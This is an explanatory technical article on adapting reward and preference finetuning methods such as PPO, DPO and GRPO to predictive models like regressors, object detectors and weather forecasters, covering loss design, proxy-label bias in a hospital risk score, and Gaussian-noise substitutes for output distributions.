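# Preference and reward finetuning for models that predict instead of generate

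## What are predictive models, and how are models finetuned on rewards?

A predictive model, or predictor, returns one output for each input. The output is usually a number or a set of numbers, such as a price, a temperature, or the edges of a box around a pedestrian. A generative model, such as a language model, instead defines a probability distribution over many possible outputs for each input. The user receives one output drawn at random from that distribution, so the same question can get different answers. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward.

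Predictors and policies both often start with pretraining on a large body of data. Finetuning is further training that adapts a pretrained model to a narrower purpose. Developers of language models commonly finetune them on rewards, which are scores for outputs that can come from a person, a metric, a simulator or another model. Researchers developed the standard methods for policies, and several steps in these methods use the policy's distribution over outputs. People also have preferences about a predictor's outputs, but a predictor has no such distribution.

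### Five kinds of predictor

The simplest kind of predictive model is a regressor, which takes a description of something and returns a quantity. For example, it might take the floor area, age and postcode of a house and return a price of €312,000.

An object detector takes an image and returns a set of boxes, one for each object it finds. Each box has four numbers for its edges, a class and a confidence. For a photograph of a street, the detector might return one box with the class "car" and a confidence of 0.93, and another for a cyclist.

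A recommender scores each item in a collection for a given user, and the scores determine the order in which the user sees the items. The social network X has published much of its recommender's code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes a system that gathers about 1,700 candidate posts when a user opens the main timeline and then scores them. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the ranking model in the 2023 version takes several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement. It returns a probability for each action the user might take, such as replying, reposting or liking. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with a weight of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. If a post has a 2% chance of a reply, a 1% chance of a repost and a 10% chance of a like, these three terms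 contribute 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33 to its score. In August 2026, X published new weights that set the reply weight at 5.0. With that weight, the reply term for the same post drops from 0.27 to 0.10, even if the predicted chance of a reply is still 2%.

A forecasting model takes the recent states of some process and predicts a later one. *Towards a Foundation Model for the Martian Atmosphere* (2026) describes the usual AI weather model as a single function, next state = f(current state, previous state). AIFS Single, a model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), fits this form. Its input is the state of the atmosphere six hours ago and now, and its output is the temperature, wind, humidity and other variables six hours ahead, on a grid with a spacing of about a quarter of a degree (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned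 weather forecast model AIFS*). For longer forecasts, the model takes its own output as the next input. AIFS Single, which ECMWF calls "the deterministic model", is in daily use and moved to version 2 in May 2026.

Finally, a controller takes the state of a machine and returns an action. For a robot, the input might be the angles and speeds of its joints, and the output a torque for each joint. Simulated robots are a common test bed (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Many controllers sample their actions, at least during training. Only deterministic controllers, which always return the same action for the same state, count as predictors.

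### Training against labels

Developers usually train a predictor by minimising a loss against labels. A label is the recorded right answer for one input: the price at which the house sold, the boxes that a person drew on the photograph, the weather that followed. (Controllers are a partial exception. Some imitate the recorded actions of an expert, but many learn from rewards from the outset.) The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the label. A common choice for continuous outputs is the mean squared error,

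L(θ) = average over examples of ( f(x; θ) − y )²

where x is the input, y the label, and θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model f. If the model returns 14 degrees and the thermometer showed 17, the example costs 9. A miss by six degrees costs 36. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats this on fresh examples.

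Moldovan and colleagues first trained AIFS Single for 260,000 steps on labels from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, covering 1979 to 2022. They then trained it for about 7,900 steps on its own successive outputs, up to 72 hours ahead. The team chose a scaling factor for each variable by experiment, so that most variables the model carries forward from one forecast step to the next would contribute about equally to the loss. The factor is 12 for geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure surfaces, and 0.025 for total precipitation. The resulting loss may not agree with the task metric, the measure by which users judge the forecasts.

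Training on labels also requires having labels, but some tasks, such as summarizing a news article or continuing a story, have no single correct answer. People can still read two summaries and say which they prefer, and reward finetuning uses these preferences.

### Reward finetuning of a language model

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea of learning from such comparisons to two independent 2011 papers on reinforcement learning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early and clear application to pretrained language models. The team, at OpenAI, began with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, gave it short excerpts from books and sampled four continuations of each. People then picked the best of the four, for example the most "positive and happy" one. The team asked for choices because people had trouble giving consistent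 absolute scores in early trials. Even so, on four-way comparisons for sentiment and for summaries, the researchers agreed among themselves only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The judges can be language models instead of humans, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes many datasets of comparisons made this way.

To turn choices into scores, researchers generally use the Bradley–Terry model of preference. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, starts from the assumption that every item i has a hidden strength pᵢ > 0 and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, and dividing through, gives

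P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [ exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b)) ] = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

for two outputs a and b to the same input x, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. A lead of one point means that a wins about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only differences count. Adding 100 to every score leaves each probability as it was, so a score has no meaning apart from the scores of rival outputs. For a choice among four, as in the GPT-2 experiments, the denominator simply has four terms.

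The reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small linear layer that returns one number for a whole text. They train it by minimising −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), averaged over all comparisons between a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻. This loss is small when the preferred output scores well above the rejected one.

With the reward model in place, finetuning proper can begin. Let π₀ be the reference model, the pretrained model from which finetuning starts, and let π be the policy under training. The aim is to maximise

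E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where E is the average over inputs from the dataset and outputs sampled from π. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL( π ‖ π₀ ) is the average, over outputs sampled from π, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). It is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as the new policy favours outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away.

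*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In the GPT-2 experiments, the judges rated only style, so the team also relied on the penalty to keep the policy close to the reference model and its text coherent and on topic.

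This objective has an exact solution. Since both terms are averages over outputs from π, they combine into one average of r − β log(π/π₀). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. Now define a new distribution,

π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible outputs y and makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of π⋆, the quantity to minimise is KL( π ‖ π⋆ ) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. So the best policy is π⋆. In words, the optimum is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(reward/β). *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states the conditions: the distributions must give positive probability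 to the same outputs, and Z(x) must be finite.

Suppose there are only two possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the less likely one has a reward two points higher. The optimum raises the probability of that answer to 45% with β = 1, to 86% with β = 0.5, and to only about 15% with β = 4. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a large β as flattening the factor exp(r/β). This keeps the result near the reference. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward.

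Developers can't compute Z(x) for a real language model because it sums over every possible text, so they approach the optimum by training. Ziegler and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that samples outputs from the model and shifts probability towards those with above-average reward. They subtracted β log(π/π₀) from each reward to include the KL penalty. With 5,000 human comparisons, this training produced continuations that judges preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% of the time for vivid description.

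Summarisation went less smoothly. After 60,000 human labels, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, yet judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The team suspected that judges were looking for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy. If so, the method had worked as designed and the judgments were at fault, which is a different failure from over-optimising an imperfect reward model.

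Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes both the separate reward model and the sampling during training. Taking logarithms in the formula for π⋆ and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π⋆(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same input. The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for both outputs and cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and the reference model:

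L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

Each step of DPO training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, with a stronger push on pairs that the current policy ranks the wrong way round. Only the gap between the two is guaranteed to grow, and Lambert points out that the probability of both outputs can fall, as long as that of the rejected one falls further. Developers of many well-known models, including Llama 3 Instruct, still adopted DPO or a variant because it is simple and takes little compute.

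### Where the recipe needs a distribution

Preference finetuning most visibly relies on generation when it samples candidates. A language model can produce several different answers to one prompt, which a judge can then compare. AIFS Single produces one forecast from a given pair of atmospheric states, and a second run produces the same forecast, so a judge has nothing to compare. By contrast, its sister model AIFS ENS, which ECMWF (2025) put into operation in July 2025, produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time.

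The recipe also needs log-probabilities. PPO adjusts the probability of each sampled output, and for every comparison DPO needs the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs under both the policy and the reference model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) assumes that these probabilities or densities are positive wherever their ratios appear. A regressor that returns €312,000 gives no probability for that figure, or for the €330,000 that a judge might have preferred, so DPO can't train it as it is, even though DPO can run on a fixed file of comparisons without sampling from the model.

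The KL penalty compares two distributions, but two versions of a house-price model give only two prices. The difference between those prices is an amount in euros, not a KL divergence. Computing a KL divergence requires first defining a distribution around each price.

A model used as a predictor therefore provides no samples, log-probabilities or KL divergence, though its network may well compute probabilities. "Non-generative" describes how the model is used. For example, X's ranking model returns the probability of a reply. The system multiplies that probability by a weight and adds the result to a score, but doesn't sample from it to decide whether a reply occurs, so the ranker counts as a predictor. An object detector's confidence of 0.93 is similar if the software only checks whether it exceeds a threshold. The reward model in the recipe is also a predictor. It can share nearly all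 of its network with a language model that writes text, but its final layer returns a single score instead of a probability for every possible next word.

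## What should a single prediction get right?

A predictor can reach the lowest loss that its training data allow and still serve its users badly. To see how, let C(ŷ, y) be the cost to the user of receiving the prediction ŷ when the outcome turns out to be y. The best prediction for an input x is the ŷ that minimises

E[ C(ŷ, Y) | x ]

which is the average cost over the outcomes Y that may follow x. Reward finetuning has the same aim with the sign reversed, because a reward is a negative cost.

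A predictor can do well on its training loss and still be misaligned with its use, because ordinary training can differ from the user's goal in three ways. First, it replaces the user's cost with a standard loss, which may train the model to predict the wrong statistic, such as the mean when the user needs a safe upper value. Second, it replaces the outcome that matters with a recorded label, which may measure something different. Third, it sums a smooth loss over individual examples, whereas the task metric may count successes or rank outputs across a whole dataset.

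### A loss that asks for the wrong statistic

Suppose a shop must order stock for a day when demand is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 140 units. Each missing unit costs €9 and each surplus unit costs €1. No single forecast can be right in all three cases, so the best one depends on how the shop measures error. The table gives the average error of three candidate forecasts under three measures.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Cost to the shop |
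|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 667 | 20.0 | €126.7 |
| 106.7 | 622 | 22.2 | €111.1 |
| 140 | 1,733 | 33.3 | €33.3 |

Expected squared error, E[(ŷ − Y)²], is lowest at the mean, 106.7, because its derivative with respect to the forecast ŷ, 2(ŷ − E[Y]), is zero only there. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median, 100. Raising the forecast by one unit adds one to the error when demand is below the forecast and subtracts one when demand is above it, and these effects balance when demand is equally likely to fall on either side.

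The shop's average cost is lowest at 140. Starting from 100, one more unit saves €9 if demand is 140 and wastes €1 in each of the other two cases, an average saving of (9 − 1 − 1)/3 = €2.33. The same calculation applies to every further unit up to 140, and any unit beyond that is surplus in all three cases. A predictor trained perfectly on squared error would therefore cost the shop more than three times the minimum.

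The loss that fits such lopsided costs is the pinball loss,

S(ŷ, y) = α · (y − ŷ) if y > ŷ, and (1 − α) · (ŷ − y) otherwise

where α lies between 0 and 1. Its average is lowest at the α-quantile, the level that the outcome stays at or below with probability α. Costs of 9 and 1 correspond to α = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and the shop's cost is exactly ten times this pinball loss. Demand stays at or below 100 only two thirds of the time, so the 0.9 quantile is 140.

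Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets out which statistics a loss can ask for at all. A statistic is elicitable if there is a loss whose average is lowest at that statistic, and nowhere else, for every distribution in a given class. Means and quantiles are elicitable, under mild conditions. The variance isn't, and the reason is short. If one value minimises the average loss under each of two distributions, it also minimises it under any mixture of the two. A demand of exactly 80 has variance zero, as does a demand of exactly 140, but an even mixture of them has variance 900. No loss on a single output can therefore train a predictor to return the variance. (Two outputs can do it, one for the mean of Y and one for the mean of Y².)

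Gneiting proves that conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk that averages over the worst cases (the worst 5%, for example), isn't elicitable either. These results also apply to rewards that score one prediction against one outcome, since such a reward is a loss with the sign reversed.

A mismatched loss also distorts comparisons between predictors. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset and compared a statistician, who forecast the true mean for each day, with a pessimist, who forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and a much lower absolute percentage error. Absolute percentage error tends to favour forecasts that are much too low, yet between 44% and 52% of respondents used it in three surveys of businesses that Gneiting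 collected.

Gneiting proposes that whoever requests a forecast should disclose the loss in advance or name the statistic they want, and *Deep Huber quantile regression networks* (2023) applies the same rule to neural networks. The choice has to come before training because the shop can't work out the best order from the mean alone. A product that sells 106 units a third of the time and 107 units otherwise also has a mean of 106.7, and its best order is 107.

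### A label that measures the wrong thing

A well-chosen loss doesn't help if the label records something other than what the user cares about. The best-known case comes from US health care, where hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so hospitals rely on commercial predictors to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used predictor's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The predictor took a year of insurance claims, excluding race, and returned a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and the hospital asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider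 it.

The label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year, and the predictor estimated it well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' 3.8. Blood pressure readings and blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were in worse health.

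Obermeyer and colleagues traced the gap to the label, which was cost. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients had costs $1,801 lower per year, probably because of poorer access to care and differences in how they and their doctors interacted. Even a perfect predictor of cost would have understated their needs. In a simulation, the team replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

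To isolate the effect of the label, the team also used the hospital's data to train three new predictors that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of held-out patients with the highest scores from each predictor.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
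| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, to 26.7%, while the group's share of all costs fell by about four percentage points. The increase is much smaller than in the simulation, probably in part because the simulation swapped patients according to illnesses from the year being predicted, information no predictor has in advance. The 26.7% is therefore a better guide than the simulation to what a new label can achieve. Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score band at the actual enrolment rates.

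The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The new label is still a proxy, because patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed. Recommenders similarly use engagement, such as clicks and replies, as a proxy for what users value.

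Often nobody has recorded a better label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, found that when a developer has only the proxy, giving the predictor more information can make it worse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where it takes fewer offences to be arrested that many times. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably offended less, yet is more likely to be arrested again. A predictor that takes the neighbourhood into account will therefore be better at forecasting arrests but worse at forecasting offences.

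More generally, they prove that an input does harm if, given the other inputs, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the prediction is linear in that input. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, extra inputs still help in general.

They also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. One predictor of cost used all 150 available inputs, while a second used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size they tried, the second predictor selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients.

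A developer may also be able to detect a distorted label from little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, were enough for a method called AEquity to identify the least biased of the three labels in the table.

### A metric that training can't follow

Sometimes the developer knows exactly how users will judge the predictor but can't train on that measure directly. Gradient descent uses how much a small change in the parameters would change the loss, and many task metrics stay the same after a small change.

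Suppose an object detector returns a box around a pedestrian. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A metric may count the box as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold, say 0.5. If both boxes are squares 100 pixels wide and the prediction lies 40 pixels too far to the left, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43, and the box counts as wrong. Moving it one pixel closer raises the IoU to 0.44, but the box still counts as wrong until the offset falls to 33⅓ pixels. The metric is constant on either side of that point, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to decide which way to move the box. Confidence scores raise the same difficulty. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* that a threshold usually has to turn these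 scores into decisions before a metric can count right and wrong answers.

A ranking can also stay the same when a prediction improves. If a recommender gives two posts scores of 0.33 and 0.30, and raising the lower score to 0.32 makes it more accurate, the order doesn't change, so a metric that depends only on the order doesn't change either.

Metrics that pool a whole dataset have a different problem, even when they have a useful gradient. Training programs work on small batches of examples, and the average of a metric over batches generally differs from its value over the whole dataset. Suppose a detector returns one box for the first image, which is correct, and nine for the second, of which one is correct. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 100% on the first image and 11% on the second, an average of 56%. Over both images together, two boxes out of ten are correct,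 or 20%. Mean average precision, a standard metric for detectors, has all of these difficulties because it matches boxes by a threshold, ranks them by confidence and pools them across images.

In *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (2023), Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues trained a model to improve panoptic quality, a metric for models that assign every pixel of an image to a class and an object. The metric divides the summed IoU of matched segments by a count of matched, spurious and missed segments, both pooled over all images, so it doesn't split into a score for each image. They instead rewarded each image's output with the sum of the IoUs of its matched segments, minus 0.3 for each spurious segment. Training on this reward with a policy gradient raised panoptic quality from 43.1% to 46.1%. The original type of model reached 45.8% only with images of 1280 × 1280 pixels instead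 of 512 × 512. At least part of the gain presumably came from rewarding what the earlier loss had missed, although the extra training itself may have helped. They could use a policy gradient because their model writes its output as a sequence of symbols and can sample different outputs for the same image. The method would need changes to work for a model with only one fixed output per image.

A predictor that scores perfectly on a metric may still disappoint its users, because the metric can itself be a proxy for what they want. Pinto and colleagues warn that validation metrics can differ considerably from what matters in real use. Reinke and colleagues, image analysis experts from more than 60 institutions, list ignoring the actual biomedical interest among the main pitfalls in choosing metrics. People may also prefer one box over another with the same IoU.

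### Is "alignment" the right word?

Pinto and colleagues speak of "misalignment" between a model's predictions and their intended use. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* uses the same word for the gap between cost and need in the hospital case. A statistician might object that this is ordinary loss design and that the new word adds nothing. The objection seems right about these cases, because the remedy is standard once somebody has noticed the mistake. Quantile regression dates from 1978, and Gneiting traces the advice to give forecasters a clear directive to a 1985 paper. The shop can fix its forecasts by changing one line of code. Obermeyer and colleagues state that their fix needed different labels but no new way of fitting the predictor.

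Developers often don't know the right loss, so they have to learn it from people or from outcomes. Suppose a shop owner knows how demand varies but can't put a price on a missing unit, because part of the cost is customers who never come back. The owner can still choose between orders. If costs are proportional to the number of units, an owner who prefers an order of 160 to one of 120 must regard a missing unit as more than 5 times as costly as a surplus one. If the same owner prefers 130 to 180, the ratio must be below 14. Any ratio in that range makes 140 the best order, so two choices are enough to find it. Learning a reward model for a language model uses the same idea, but here the loss has only one unknown number.

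The reply has limits, because comparisons can also teach the wrong loss. If the judge sees each day's actual demand and picks whichever order would have been cheaper, an order of 100 beats an order of 140 whenever demand is 80 or 100, which is two days out of three. A Bradley–Terry reward model that sees only the orders would then give 100 the higher score, even though it costs the shop nearly four times as much on average. A reward model that also takes the day's demand as an input avoids the simplest form of this error. But averaging over days requires the size of each loss, and choices made in hindsight reveal those sizes only if judges choose less consistently when the difference between losses is small.

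A model that learns from outcomes doesn't need a judge. A shop can record its profits, for example, and decision-focused learning trains a predictor on how well the decisions based on its predictions turn out. But a prediction can change the outcomes, so Obermeyer's team had to check that the care programme hadn't already altered the health measures they used to judge the scores.

When the true outcome is expensive to measure, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small subset of people and using that subset to choose the model's inputs. A natural extension would be to pretrain a predictor on plentiful proxy labels and then finetune it on the subset, much as developers pretrain language models on large amounts of text and then finetune them on a few thousand human judgments. The word "alignment" fits that setting, where developers have to find out what people want from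 a prediction, but it is less useful for the shop with known costs or for a hospital whose records already contain a better label.

Mean average precision has a known definition, so there is no reward function to learn, but developers can't optimise it by ordinary gradient descent. Reward finetuning methods can help because many of them need only the value of the reward, not its gradient.

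## What can stand in for the missing distribution over outputs?

A predictor defines a degenerate distribution over outputs, in which its single output has probability one and everything else has probability zero. The KL penalty is useless on such distributions because it is zero if a prediction stays the same and infinite if it moves at all, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model prices a house at €312,000 and the finetuned model prices it at €312,001. The output €312,001 has probability one under the finetuned policy π and zero under the reference π₀, so the ratio π/π₀ in the KL divergence is 1/0 and the divergence is infinite. It would also be infinite if the finetuned model's price were €412,000.

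The formula for the best policy also fails. Outputs with zero probability under the reference model stay at zero, so the formula always gives back the reference model.

To use the standard methods, a developer has to replace the single point with a distribution that has some width. The four main ways to do this are adding noise to the output, adding noise to the parameters, choosing among a fixed set of candidates, and writing the output as discrete tokens.

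### Gaussian noise on the output

The simplest substitute treats the prediction f as the centre of a normal (Gaussian) distribution. During training, the model's output becomes

y = f(x; θ) + s · ε

where ε is a random draw from the standard normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the noise. The density of an output y is proportional to exp( −(y − f)² / (2s²) ). If the reference model has prediction f₀ and the same s, the log-ratio of the two densities is

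log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) = [ (y − f₀)² − (y − f)² ] / (2s²)

The KL divergence is the average of this over draws from π. The average of (y − f)² is s², by the definition of a standard deviation. The average of (y − f₀)² is s² + (f − f₀)², because y varies around f, which itself lies f − f₀ away from the reference. The two s² terms cancel, which leaves

KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = (f − f₀)² / (2s²)

So the penalty becomes the squared distance from the reference prediction. With s = €10,000, moving the predicted price of the house from €312,000 to €330,000 gives a divergence of 1.62. With s = €1,000 it gives 162, and as s shrinks to zero the divergence grows without limit. The full penalty, β times the divergence, depends on β and s only through β/s², so a developer can hold the model closer to its reference by raising β or reducing s. Suppose the reference prediction is 10, the reward is −(y − 12)² and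 β/s² = 1. The best centre is then 11⅓, two thirds of the way to the target.

If the model returns several numbers, the squared distances add up. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Images as Continuous Actions*, used this for a language model that zooms in on part of an image before answering questions about it. An existing version wrote the region's coordinates as text. The team instead added five small output layers, four for the centres of the distributions over the box's coordinates and one for their shared s. They point out that a fixed set of coordinates would be enough for supervised training, but that GRPO, the policy gradient method they used, needs random variation. Supervised training had set only the centres, so they had no reference value for s. They therefore penalised the squared distance between the new and old centres, and dropped the penalty if there had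 been no supervised stage.

On a visual search benchmark, the model with Gaussian noise answered 87.4% of questions correctly, and the version that wrote coordinates as text answered 86.4%. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, raised accuracy to 89.0%. The numerical and text versions went through reward training with the same settings, so the difference between them measures the benefit of numerical coordinates, not of reward finetuning.

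### Policy gradients with a noisy output

Once the output is random, a policy gradient method can train the model. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, starts from the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π, which turns the gradient of an average reward into an average that a program can estimate from draws:

∇ E[ R(y) ] = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

For Gaussian noise with a fixed s, ∇ log π(y|x) is (y − f)/s² times ∇f, the gradient of the prediction. Substituting this gives

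∇ E[ R(y) ] = E[ (R(y) − b) · (y − f) ] / s² · ∇f

The baseline b can be any number that doesn't depend on y. Each draw pulls the prediction towards itself if its reward is above b and pushes it away if its reward is below b. The choice of b doesn't change the estimate's average, because y − f averages zero, but a good choice makes the estimate less erratic. Pinto and colleagues, whose model could already sample, used the reward of a second draw as the baseline.

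The formula doesn't contain the reward's gradient, so it also works for flat metrics. The detector's box, for example, lies 40 pixels too far to the left and counts as correct only when the offset is at most 33⅓ pixels. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 pixels to the horizontal position, about 25% of draws count as correct. Moving the mean one pixel closer raises this to about 29%, so the average reward has a slope even though the metric is flat. But the noise has to be wide enough. With a standard deviation of 1 pixel, a correct draw would have to land more than six standard deviations from the mean, so training would almost never encounter one.

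Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for language models, draws a group of outputs for the same input and compares them with each other. It gives each draw the advantage

Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean reward of the group ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

GRPO can make several updates with the same draws, so it keeps track of how much each update has changed their probabilities. It computes the ratio ρᵢ = π(yᵢ|x) / π_old(yᵢ|x), where π_old is the policy that produced the draws, and maximises the average of

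min( ρᵢ · Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 0.8, 1.2) · Aᵢ )

usually minus a KL penalty. The clip function replaces ratios below 0.8 or above 1.2 with those limits, so the model gains nothing from making a good draw more than 20% likelier in one round. With Gaussian noise, the clip limits how far a prediction can move. A good draw one standard deviation above the old centre reaches the limit once the centre has moved up by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the house-price model, with s = €10,000, that is about €2,000.

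*Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cazaux, Rudd and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to connect such methods to a pretrained forecaster of financial returns. The first passes the forecaster's internal features to a new network, which produces the distribution over forecasts. This makes exploration easier, but the new network starts untrained, so the paper suggests keeping the forecaster's parameters fixed at first. The second uses the forecaster itself as the policy, so no new network can corrupt what it has learned.

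The reward is 2 · exp(−MSE) − 1, where MSE is the mean squared error of the forecast. For small errors this is close to 1 − 2 · MSE, so the best prediction is still roughly the mean, as in ordinary training. The reward levels off at −1 for large errors, so outliers have little influence.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make predictions less accurate when the reward is based on numerical error. In *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to regressors that write numbers digit by digit. With decimal digits, the root mean squared error averaged over 100 datasets was 0.563 with the division and 0.548 without it. They suspect that the division biases the gradient.

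A short calculation for Gaussian noise suggests that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards shifts the best prediction from the mean towards the median. If the reward is the negative squared error and the prediction is many standard deviations of the noise from the label, the average pull towards the label is proportional to the error. The standard deviation of the rewards is also proportional to the error, so dividing by it leaves only the error's direction. Large and small misses then pull equally hard, as they do under absolute error.

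### Why preference pairs push the prediction too far

Gaussian noise also supplies the log-ratios that DPO needs. For any output y, the log-ratio factors into (f − f₀)(2y − f − f₀) / (2s²). Subtracting the log-ratio of the rejected output y⁻ from that of the preferred output y⁺ and multiplying by β gives the margin

m = (β/s²) · (f − f₀) · (y⁺ − y⁻)

and the loss is −log σ(m), where σ is still the logistic function. The margin is linear in f. If people prefer the higher of two numbers, every increase in f increases the margin and lowers the loss, even after f has passed the preferred number.

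Suppose β/s² = 1, the reference prediction is 10, and a judge prefers 12 to 11. The margin is then f − 10.

| Prediction f | Distance from the preferred answer | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.693 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.127 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.00005 |

A prediction of 15 is further from the preferred answer than the reference was, yet its loss is about 19 times lower than the loss at 12. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that the strength of each pair's push is proportional to σ(−m). In this example, training slows as σ(−m) falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 at 12 and 0.007 at 15. It never reaches zero, so how far the prediction overshoots depends on when the developer stops training.

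The cause is the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to each output, β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus a constant. When π and π₀ are Gaussians of equal width, this reward is linear in y, so it can represent "higher is better" or "lower is better", but not "close to 12 is best".

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps, behave similarly. Each step has a Gaussian distribution, so DPO again compares squared errors. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) finetuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO and found that the margin kept growing while the model's errors rose on both rejected and preferred images.

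They fixed this by limiting the weight on the rejected image's gradient, so that a small step can't increase the error on the preferred image. The same rule would stop the overshoot in the example. At f = 15, the gradients of half the squared error are 3 for the preferred answer and 4 for the rejected one, so the weight can be at most 3² / (3 · 4) = ¾. At that weight, the combined gradient is 3 − ¾ · 4 = 0, and the prediction stops rising.

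Disagreement between judges also gives the loss a finite minimum. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) writes the DPO loss with each ordering of a pair weighted by its probability. If a share p of judges prefers y⁺, the loss becomes

L = −p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

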